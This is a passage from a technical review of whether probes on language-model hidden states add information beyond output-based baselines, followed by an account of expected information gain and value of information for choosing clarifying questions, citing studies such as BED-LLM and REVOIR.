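Their method is simple. For each of 50 labelled questions, run the model on the question with every candidate answer, and subtract the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one. The average of these differences is a direction, δ:

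δ = (1/50) Σ [h(qᵢ, right answer) − average of h(qᵢ, wrong answers)]

A new answer's score is δ · h(q, a), where δ is scaled to length one, and the method picks the highest-scoring candidate. It reportedly beat log-probability by up to 32 percentage points on knowledge benchmarks. This is weak evidence that hidden states contain more information than the output, because the baseline was too easy to beat.

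Log-probability depends on wording as well as meaning, so a correct answer that is long or oddly phrased can score below a wrong one that is short and common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, this baseline was right only 35 to 44 per cent of the time in the three smallest models, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Like the probe in *Inside-Out*, δ also had the advantage of labelled examples, which log-probability did not.

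Hidden states did worse against a stronger baseline. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, discussed earlier, the same researchers compared their hidden-state readout with the best output-based score. The readout did worse than that score on all three knowledge benchmarks, but not on TruthfulQA.

Those losses don't directly contradict *Inside-Out*, because they were on multiple-choice questions, while *Inside-Out* used short answers that the model generated. But an advantage over log-probability alone deserves little weight.

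### Controlling for output confidence

A probe can also predict errors just by recovering the model's confidence in its next token. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal this explains. The target was the model's loss, or surprise, on each token of Wikipedia text, so the results concern next-token prediction and only indirectly whether an answer is right.

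The controls were the probability of the top token and the length of the hidden-state vector. Carmichael removed their influence with a partial rank correlation:

1. Rank all the tokens by probe score, by loss and by each control.
2. Predict the probe-score ranks from the control ranks with a linear regression, and keep the errors. Do the same for the loss ranks.
3. Correlate the two sets of errors.

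If there is just one control z, this is equivalent to:

ρ(x, y | z) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √[(1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²)]

Suppose the probe score x and the loss y have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence z. Controlling for z, the partial correlation between x and y is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22. More than half of the original correlation is due to their shared correlation with confidence.

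In GPT-2 Small, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with the two controls, and to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output. Across 14 models, the two controls removed between 43.8 and 75.8 per cent of the correlation, and 60.3 per cent on average.

Carmichael then trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final layer's hidden state and added its prediction as a control. This is a demanding test because that state completely determines the output. At GPT-2 Small's best layer, the partial correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.140. The middle layers therefore contained some information about the loss that this predictor could not recover from the final layer, although a better predictor might recover more of it.

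How much hidden states add varies widely between models. The Pythia models, which share a training recipe but differ in size, had partial correlations of 0.21 to 0.38, except for those with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, which had about 0.10. These exceptions were the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and a version of the larger one trained on data with duplicates removed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the partial correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, while the model's predictions of text kept improving.

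Carmichael's title overstates the role of architecture. No other Pythia model had 24 layers or 16 heads, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered, or whether something else about those models did. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but their partial correlations are 0.093 and 0.313, so training clearly matters too. *Inside-Out* also found a much larger advantage for hidden states in a Mistral model than in a Llama model of about the same size. It found only a small advantage for Qwen3-32B, which fits Carmichael's results less well because every Qwen model Carmichael tested kept a substantial signal.

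Carmichael also reports a practical benefit. When the probe and the confidence score each flag 20 per cent of cases on question-answering tasks, about one error in eight is flagged by the probe but not by the score. But random flags would also catch some errors that the score misses. If the score catches 35 per cent of errors, randomly flagging a fifth of all cases would catch a fifth of the remaining 65 per cent, or 13 per cent of all errors. Carmichael calculated the same random baseline for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe caught 14.9 per cent. The question-answering tasks have no such baseline, so one in eight could be little better than chance.

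*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies a similar control to predicting correctness. It fits a combined baseline to output-side information, then adds hidden states and measures the change in AUROC.

| Task | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

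All four confidence intervals lie above zero, so the hidden states added something to the output and the text. The first task had little room for improvement, because for Qwen knowing only the identifier gave an AUROC of 0.98. The gains on multiple choice are large enough to be useful, but much smaller than the gap between a probe and a weak baseline.

Evidence from numerical facts suggests that hidden states help less when a model's answers are inconsistent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, asked six models for facts such as the year a historical figure died, usually 20 times each. They sorted these figures by how much the model's answers about them varied, divided them into overlapping groups, and trained a separate probe in each group to predict the true year. The probes were less accurate in groups with more variable answers, with a rank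 correlation of −0.98 between variability and accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

When a model's answers are inconsistent, its hidden states therefore tend to contain less information about the truth, at least in a form that a linear probe can use. Obscure people probably account for much of this, since the training data would contain little about them. The result does not rule out hidden knowledge about individual questions, but it suggests that models have less of it on the questions where it would help most.

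### Hard questions and telltale wording

A probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers may be detecting that the question is hard, or that it contains certain words. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a probe with unusually thorough baselines for question difficulty and wording.

Their target was sensitivity to irrelevant details in physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 36 J, whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats from the first version to the last, a 2.8-fold drop in probability. Mishra and colleagues counted a problem as sensitive if any version lowered the log-probability by at least 0.5 nats. They used a computer algebra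 system to check that the details could not affect the answers.

They then predicted sensitivity for 135 problems, each with four versions, always testing on a problem that the predictor had not seen.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correctness probe on hidden states | 0.766 |
| Sensitivity probe on hidden states | 0.760 |
| Classifier fitted to token entropy | 0.727 |
| Classifier fitted to nine output and prompt measurements | 0.705 |
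| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe scores 0.11 higher than the words of the prompt and 0.033 higher than fitted entropy, the latter with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Mishra and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the problems 10,000 times and taking the difference between the two predictors' scores on each resample. Pairing the scores matters because a resample with many easy cases raises both.

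The probe had a slightly better Brier score than entropy, 0.204 against 0.214, but missed more sensitive problems at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised their AUROC by 0.067, with an interval that just includes zero. This gain seems to overstate what hidden states add, because the nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone.

Difficulty seems to be part of the signal, since the correctness probe predicted sensitivity just as well despite being trained for a different purpose. It does not seem to be the whole signal, because the sensitivity probe's AUROC was still 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain. The sensitivity probe also benefited from the choice of layer, as 0.760 is the best result from 28 layers and the interval does not account for that choice.

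*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found less benefit from hidden states. Its baselines predict correctness from features of the prompt, including a broad question category that largely captures difficulty (accuracy in the three categories was 62.2, 33.3 and 19.5 per cent). Hidden states improved on the best prompt baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all questions but did 2.5 points worse on "obscure" questions. Both differences were smaller than the variation between test sets.

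The paper gives a plausible reason. The network computes the decision to refuse or make something up, so its hidden states must contain information about that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to correctness.

### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is the most direct way to rule out question difficulty as an explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, makes this comparison at an early stage of the model's reasoning. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each question gives facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

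Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. On a first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. This baseline contained nothing about difficulty, which weakens the evidence for hidden states. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and four other facts about the question to the baseline.

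| Predictor | AUROC on the second set |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

When the baseline included question features, the gain from hidden states was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Because the interval includes zero, it is uncertain whether hidden states added anything across all the questions together.

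Some signal remained when comparing answers to the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time (interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for token confidence and question features. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

The hidden states were not needed to make the prediction, though. A simple classifier that used only word counts from the same tokens scored 75 per cent on the same pairs.

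The probe may also have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, rather than an error in its logic. In most pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer before the right one did. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of those pairs, but in only 52 per cent of the others.

The result has not carried over to other settings. On grade-school arithmetic, the probe chose the right answer in 53 per cent of pairs, and on another version of the same model it did so in 57 per cent. Both intervals include 50 per cent.

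### Implausible falsehoods

Many early probes were trained on true and false statements that researchers had written from templates. An influential set by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) includes false statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results and examined whether such data could support conclusions about a model's own errors.

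The original probe was a small neural network trained on statements about five topics and tested on statements about a sixth. In the reproduction, its average accuracy was 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B, two old models. On 245 sentences that OPT itself had written, the best accuracy was 64 per cent. Choosing a new cutoff on separate data raised this to 73 per cent. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from poor calibration.

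The best layers also changed, from middle layers on the template statements to layers near the end on the model's own sentences. A layer chosen using templates would have been a poor choice for real use.

Servedio and colleagues identify several reasons why templates can be misleading. Random substitutions produce absurd statements, such as a zebra that flies, which a model would almost never write. Some true statements are about facts the model never learned, so there is no reason to expect its hidden states to represent them as true. Some properties, such as whether a chemical element is a solid, a liquid or a gas, also have far fewer possible values than others, such as which country a city is in.

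Servedio and colleagues propose two ways to build replacement data. The first keeps the templates but chooses false values that are plausible to the model, as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. It also drops a fact if the true statement is not among the most plausible candidates, on the assumption that the model does not know it. The second has the model answer ordinary questions and uses its answers as the data. They conclude that the new data partly support the earlier findings, but that probes still have trouble with text the model generated.

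The perplexity filter keeps facts for which the model already assigns the truth a fairly high probability, so token probabilities may also do well on the same data. A probe tested this way still needs to be compared with an output baseline.

### Privileged access

If hidden states contain information that is hard to infer from the text, a model might be able to report it. Psychologists call a similar advantage in people "privileged access". Testing for it requires comparing the model's reports about itself with the predictions of an outsider who sees only the input.

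*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this comparison for an experiment called biofeedback. The original researchers measured a model's hidden states along some direction for a set of sentences and divided the values into two classes. They then showed the model sentences with their class labels and asked it to label new ones. Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did better than chance, and the researchers interpreted this as the models monitoring their own activations.

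Singh and colleagues tested a linear classifier whose only input was the average of the input vectors, before the first layer had processed them. When the labels came from the main directions of variation in the hidden states, this classifier typically did as well as the model or better.

Other labels came from a probe trained to recognise descriptions of unethical acts. A model could predict these labels by judging the ethics of each sentence, without access to its own activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, which produced a direction in the hidden states with no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always guessing the more common class.

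The shuffled test is fairer but also harder, because a model has to learn an arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples. Failure on this test shows that the original success is not good evidence that models have access to their hidden states, but it does not prove that they lack access.

Singh and colleagues state the requirement formally as low mutual information I(t; y) between the input t and the label y, and high mutual information I(h(t); y) between the hidden state h(t) and y. Taken literally, this is impossible for an ordinary run, because the network computes h(t) from t, so h(t) cannot contain more information about y than t does. The condition makes sense only if it refers to what an outsider with limited ability can extract from the text, so the result of any such test depends on how capable that outsider is.

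Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 criterion from Song and colleagues, under which a model has privileged access only if its reports are more reliable than those of any outside process that uses the same amount of computation or less. Kadavath and colleagues ran a simple version of this comparison when they tested whether one model could predict another's successes, and they got mixed results.

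A second experiment tested whether models detect steering of their hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B often reported steering when it had occurred and rarely when nothing had changed. But it also reported steering when the only change was added text telling it to be obsessed with some topic. When asked whether the text, the hidden states or neither had been altered, it performed near chance. It may therefore have detected a change without being able to identify the source.

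The same criticism limits what we can conclude from a model's confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a stored hidden state affects Gemma's rating of its answer, so the model does use that state. But someone who read only the question and the answer might have predicted the rating equally well.

### Controls for a convincing study

A convincing study would fit its baseline to the same labels as the probe. The baseline would use every signal that is easy to compute, including token probabilities, P(True), answer length and features of the question, and the probe would use all of these plus the hidden states. The same applies to probes that predict whether a tool call will help.

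Combining the inputs takes some care. In early versions of his study, Kirin compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together. There were 24,576 hidden-state numbers and only a handful of baseline features, so in one dataset the baseline kept about 0.01 per cent of the weight, and the combined predictor was almost identical to the probe. Compressing only the hidden states solved the problem.

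Several other controls deal with specific shortcuts:

- **The text.** Train a capable classifier on exactly the tokens that the probe reads, or probe a different model that reads them, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma.
- **Difficulty.** Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, and report this separately from the result across questions.
- **Answers already given.** Stop reading before the text states an answer, and choose the stopping point without using the labels. Kirin's earlier test read everything up to a line marked "final answer", but 56 per cent of the answers in one dataset had already stated the correct conclusion by then.
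- **Unfinished answers.** Allow enough tokens. With a limit of 224, only 60.6 per cent of the looped model's arithmetic answers counted as correct. With 448, 94.2 per cent of those with a readable final answer were correct, so many of the original "errors" were answers that had been cut short.
- **Order.** If a probe compares two answers, test it with each one first. One of Kirin's earlier scorers had learned to prefer whichever answer came first, which inflated its results.
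- **Chance.** Test random directions and shuffled labels, because the true chance level can be higher than it looks. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post about an unsupervised method for finding truth in hidden states, points out that random probes score above 50 per cent. On a task where random choice would succeed 28 per cent of the time, Kirin's probes with shuffled labels scored 33 to 42 per cent.

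The study also has to be large enough to detect a small advantage over a good baseline. In the physics experiment, the interval for the difference between the probe and fitted entropy extended about 0.11 on either side. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so Mishra and colleagues would have needed about 1,400 problems instead of 135 for the interval around a difference of 0.033 to exclude zero.

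## How is expected information gain computed for a language model?

A program can decide whether to search or ask the user a question by comparing the expected information gain of each option. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for comparing experiments. Computing it requires a set of possibilities, the probability of each, and the probability of every answer under each possibility.

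### The formula

Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as what a user means, and let y be the answer to a question x. The expected gain is the entropy of θ before the answer minus its average entropy afterwards:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y)

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive an equivalent form. Both terms are averages of a logarithm over the joint distribution p(θ, y), so they combine into a single sum:

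EIG(x) = Σ p(θ, y) log [p(θ | y) / p(θ)] = Σ p(θ, y) log [p(θ, y) / (p(θ) p(y))]

The last expression is the mutual information between θ and y. It is never negative, and it stays the same if θ and y trade places, which gives a third form:

EIG(x) = H(y) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ)

In words, this is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if θ were already known.

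Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia and is equally likely to mean the American state or the country, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The program could ask whether the user lives in the United States. Suppose the reply points to the right reading 90 per cent of the time. Either reply changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. The third form gives the same result, because the reply has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.47 bits of that would remain even if the user's meaning were given.

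A single reply can increase uncertainty. If the program gives the state a probability of 90 per cent, a "no", which happens 18 per cent of the time, makes the two readings equally likely and raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1. The more common "yes" lowers the entropy to 0.10 bits, so the question still has an expected gain of 0.21 bits.

### Uncertain answers that teach nothing

Even a maximally uncertain observation can carry no information about the question. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin instead of asking where the user lives. The result has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the reply in the first example. But knowing which Georgia the user means doesn't make the toss any more predictable, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

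Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, show how this affects the choice of questions in a guessing game. The player must identify a famous person and already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The numbers are illustrative and given in bits.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the person were known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
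| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A program that used only the first column of numbers would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi that has this weakness. The method's stated aim was to predict how much a clarification would help. It simulates several clarifications, pools the model's answers and calculates the entropy of the pool, but doesn't subtract the entropy that would remain after each clarification.

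When the observation is the next token, the first term of the third form is the token entropy, so token entropy is only an upper bound on how much a fork in the text can matter.

### Estimating the gain by sampling

Nobody can list everything a user might mean, so programs work with a sample of possibilities that the language model generates:

1. Have the model propose N hypotheses that fit the conversation so far, and several candidate questions.
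2. For each question, have the model predict the answer as if each hypothesis in turn were true.
3. For each possible answer, update the probabilities of the hypotheses and compute their entropy.
4. Average those entropies, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtract the result from the current entropy.

The third form of the equation makes the update unnecessary. Choudhury and colleagues use this estimator:

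EIG(x) ≈ H(p̂) − (1/N) Σ H(p(y | θₙ, x)), where p̂(y) = (1/N) Σ p(y | θₙ, x)

Say there are four hypotheses, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 under two of them and 0.05 under the other two. The average probability is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The entropies under the individual hypotheses average 0.29 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.71 bits. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.5 under all four, the gain would be zero.

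Choudhury and colleagues use only multiple-choice questions and read the answer probabilities from the model's logits, which is less noisy than sampling answers and counting them. Subtracting the second term requires no further calls to the model because both terms use the same predictions.

The estimate covers only the uncertainty among the sampled hypotheses. If the model never proposes the right one, the program will choose the best question for telling wrong hypotheses apart.

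### Battleship

A board game allows a cleaner test, because a program can compute the answers without a language model. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) adapted Battleship so that a "captain" can shoot at a square or ask a yes-or-no question about where the ships are. A "spotter" who sees the whole board answers. The captain has 15 questions and 40 shots.

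The researchers translate each question into a short computer program that returns "yes" or "no" for any board. Running it on many sampled boards that fit the game so far gives p, the probability that the true answer is "yes". If the spotter gives the wrong reply with probability ε, the gain has an exact formula:

EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

H_b is the entropy of an event with two outcomes. The researchers set ε to 0.1, so the gain cannot exceed 0.53 bits, as in the first Georgia example. The gain is 0.53 bits when half the boards would give a "yes" and 0.21 bits when a tenth would.

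The language model proposed up to ten questions, and the program asked the one with the highest gain. This raised the average gain per question by up to 0.227 bits, to as much as about 0.50 bits, or 94.2 per cent of the ceiling. It also cut the share of questions with no gain from 18.5 to 0.2 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6 to 1.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

Better questions barely improved these two models' play, though. Their targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, rose by less than 0.03. Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 only when a program also used the sampled boards to choose the shots and to decide when to ask. With all this help, it beat GPT-5 in 67 per cent of matched games at about 1 per cent of the cost. The weaker models apparently couldn't use the information they obtained to choose good moves.

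GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with its questions or its shots, possibly because it already played similarly. Newer models may therefore gain little from such help in a game this simple.

### Twenty questions

Outside board games, the language model usually has to supply the hypotheses and predict the answers itself. Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories: animals, celebrities and things. Another copy of the same model answered the questions. The table shows success rates averaged over 18 combinations of category and model.

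| How the program chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest expected gain (the full method) | 70.7% |
| Most uncertain answer | 57.6% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 55.4% |
| Highest gain, computed from entropy over hypotheses instead of answers | 42.2% |
| The model reasoned in writing, then asked | 39.5% |
| The model picked from the same kind of candidates by its own judgement | 38.6% |
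| The model simply asked | 30.3% |
| Highest gain, without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 26.8% |

Subtracting the second term added 13 percentage points, the difference between the first two rows. Checking the hypotheses mattered even more. The full method discards any hypothesis that makes an earlier answer too unlikely, then treats the rest as equally probable. Without this check, even GPT-4o often proposed people or animals that contradicted earlier answers, and the resulting poor probabilities made the method do worse than letting the model choose its questions freely.

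The fourth row reflects a problem specific to language models. The joint distribution of hypotheses and answers should be the same whichever is sampled first, but a language model's probabilities usually depend on the order. Choudhury and colleagues recommend relying on the model's probabilities for whichever quantity is simpler. In this game that is the answer, since "yes" and "no" are far easier to compare than every animal the model could name.

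Their second test gave less clear results. The model asked a simulated user five questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer gave no improvement over letting the model ask its own, perhaps because people's answers to irrelevant questions also vary. Choosing by expected information gain led to higher ratings, most clearly when the simulated user was a different kind of model. However, the model that played the user also rated the films.

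### Training models to ask informative questions

Simulating answers before every question takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to reward the model for information gain during training, so that it learns to write informative questions directly.

During training, the user's true goal G is known. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question Q and its answer A for making that goal more probable, given the conversation x:

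R = (1/L) [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)]

L is the number of tokens in the description of the goal. The formula gives the gain from one exchange, so it can be negative. Without the division by L, the average gain over goals and answers would equal the expected information gain, provided the model's probabilities were coherent and matched how often each goal and answer occurs.

If the simulated user revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model could earn a high reward by asking something vague. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulator that gives details only when a question is specific and relevant.

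A 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to ask questions on behalf of an agent in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to serve simulated customers. The agent's success rate rose from 16.5 to 18.3 per cent on the 115 retail tasks and from 14.3 to 17.3 per cent on the 50 airline tasks, which were not part of the training. Each gain amounts to about two extra successes. The average gain over five agents was 3.7 per cent, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

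Rewarding only the first term, ln P(G | x, Q, A), reduced the average success rate to 12.8 per cent, below the 15.4 per cent for an agent that asked nothing. The drop is hard to attribute to information gain, because the training algorithm compares questions only with others written for the same conversation. The second term is identical for all of them, so removing it shouldn't change which question scores highest. The drop may come from how the two versions of the reward score a decision not to ask, or from chance.

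*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a similar reward in a method called CIGAsk, but computes it with a frozen copy of the model. The reward compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables.

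An information reward doesn't teach a model when to ask, because it gives no credit when the model asks nothing. CIGAsk therefore adds a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear request. This addition raised the share of ambiguous requests that the trained model asked about from about 17.1 per cent to about 87.3 per cent, but the model also asked about roughly 26.0 per cent of the clear ones. Only about 16 per cent of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the conversations in which the model asked a question didn't need one.

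### When information would not change the decision

Since expected information gain is never negative, it can't by itself show that a question isn't worth asking. Value of information can, because it measures how much an answer would improve the program's next action. If U(a, θ) is how good action a is when θ is true, then:

VoI(x) = Σ p(y) maxₐ E[U(a, θ) | y] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

The program should ask a question when the question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, and is equally likely to mean the country or the US state, answering immediately is right half the time. Asking which one the user means raises this to 90 per cent, so the question has a value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

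If the user had asked whether Georgia has a coast, the same clarifying question would still have a gain of 0.53 bits. But both Georgias have a coast, so the program would answer "yes" whatever the user replied, and the clarifying question would have a value of zero.

The value can be zero even when the two readings need different answers. Say the program is 95 per cent sure that the user wants the state's capital. The expected gain is 0.12 bits, but the program will answer "Atlanta" whatever the user replies, because the state remains more likely, at 68 per cent, even if the reply points to the country.

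The reverse can happen when a mistake would do serious harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a folder holds the only copy of someone's work, the expected information gain from asking is at most 0.08 bits. It is still well worth asking before deleting the folder.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) estimates this value by simulation, with a method called REVOIR. A language model generates several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question, revises the weights, chooses an action and scores the result. The assistant asks the question only if the expected score after the reply, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the expected score for acting immediately.

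The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that maximises information gain instead, using CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. When the conversation ended with the program's answer, the two versions gave answers of similar quality. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, the information-gain version and another that asked until entropy fell below a threshold needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The theory predicts this if some of the extra questions reduced uncertainty that was irrelevant to the answer.

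In a variant tested on a small Llama model, users could correct wrong answers. REVOIR relied on these corrections and needed fewer exchanges overall than the other methods. On ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

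REVOIR evaluates questions only one exchange ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. It also relies on the language model's estimates of how good an outcome would be, and a poor estimate could make a useless question look valuable or a necessary one look pointless. The evidence so far comes from simulated users.

### Beliefs that drift when nothing is learned

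Simulating replies makes sense only if the model's beliefs are coherent. Its probability before a reply should equal the average of its possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each reply is. In the first Georgia example, the probability of the state moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, which averages to the original 0.5. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

A violation can produce a positive estimate of information gain when nothing relevant has been learned. Suppose a model reads the result of an irrelevant coin toss and becomes 70 per cent confident that the user means the state, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88, so the first form of the equation would give the toss an information gain of 0.12 bits. The estimator in *BED-LLM* avoids this particular error because it doesn't involve querying the model for its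 beliefs after a simulated answer. This may partly explain why it did better than the version that measured entropy over hypotheses.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the condition with data that the model generates itself. If the model has seen outcomes z₁ to zₙ from a process in which order doesn't matter, its prediction for the next outcome should equal its average prediction for any later one:

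p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

One example is a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have been observed. If a model fills in the missing results one at a time, it shouldn't matter whether it starts with patient 51 or patient 100.

One experiment gave models 50 coin-like outcomes, let them continue the sequence, and checked whether the averages and correlations stayed within the range expected of a proper Bayesian model. Most models passed over 25 further outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. When the sequence consisted of numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

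Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian. But the longer tests are hard to pass, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step would go wrong at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step sequences. The models tested are also old, and the tasks are unlike ordinary questions.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate the condition. To see how much this worsens predictions, they compared two Qwen2.5 models with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 examples, the models' loss exceeded the ideal predictor's by 0.011 to 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols, and by 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. These figures include a small correction that keeps any symbol's probability from being close to zero.

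The losses are small, but they were measured on predictions from examples that the researchers supplied, and simulating an answer requires a model to condition on its own output. After 256 examples, counting how often each symbol has appeared also gives nearly ideal predictions.

Two other studies suggest that drift is mostly an early effect. *Position* (2025) reports that the predictions of networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples and then settled. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers before stabilising. Starting the list with a few answers sampled independently reduced the drift, as did training the model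 to match its own later predictions.

They interpret the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy results make this doubtful. On common-sense questions, the stabilised answers were right 50 per cent of the time, while the model's direct answers were right 78 per cent of the time. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent, but calibration error rose from 0.127 to 0.197. A model can therefore settle into a consistent belief that is less accurate than its first answer, and greater coherence doesn't necessarily improve calibration.

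The same condition applies to written reasoning, which adds no outside evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's belief before reasoning predicts how that belief will change. For a coherent model, the slope of the change against the initial belief is zero. If a model usually becomes more confident in the answer it already leans towards, regardless of that answer's merits, the fall in entropy during reasoning would look like information gain even though the model had learned nothing.

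## Can information gain be read from hidden states?

Estimating expected information gain by simulation is slow because a program has to predict the answer to every candidate question under every hypothesis. If the hidden state at the end of a question already encoded the expected gain, a probe could read it from a single run of the model. But few studies have looked for expected gain in hidden states, and two related quantities are easy to mistake for it.

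### Gain, change and need

A program can compute expected gain before any answer arrives, but it can compute the change a particular answer causes only after receiving that answer. Need is whether the model would fail without help, regardless of what the help would be.

Suppose a player in a guessing game has 16 equally likely candidates left and asks a question that is true of four of them. A "yes" would remove 2 bits of uncertainty and a "no" 0.42 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores questions by the actual change in uncertainty, so this question would score either 2 bits or 0.42, depending on the answer. Before asking, the player has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly, so their need for help is the same whichever question they choose.

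A model can need help and still gain nothing from the help available. For example, a calculator is no use to a model that can't recall a historical date.

### Belief states in small transformers

Expected gain depends on the probabilities of the hypotheses, so one way to find it would be to recover those probabilities from hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, showed that small transformers can hold such probabilities. Their training data came from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can keep a running probability b(i) for each state i, called a belief state. After token x, the new belief is:

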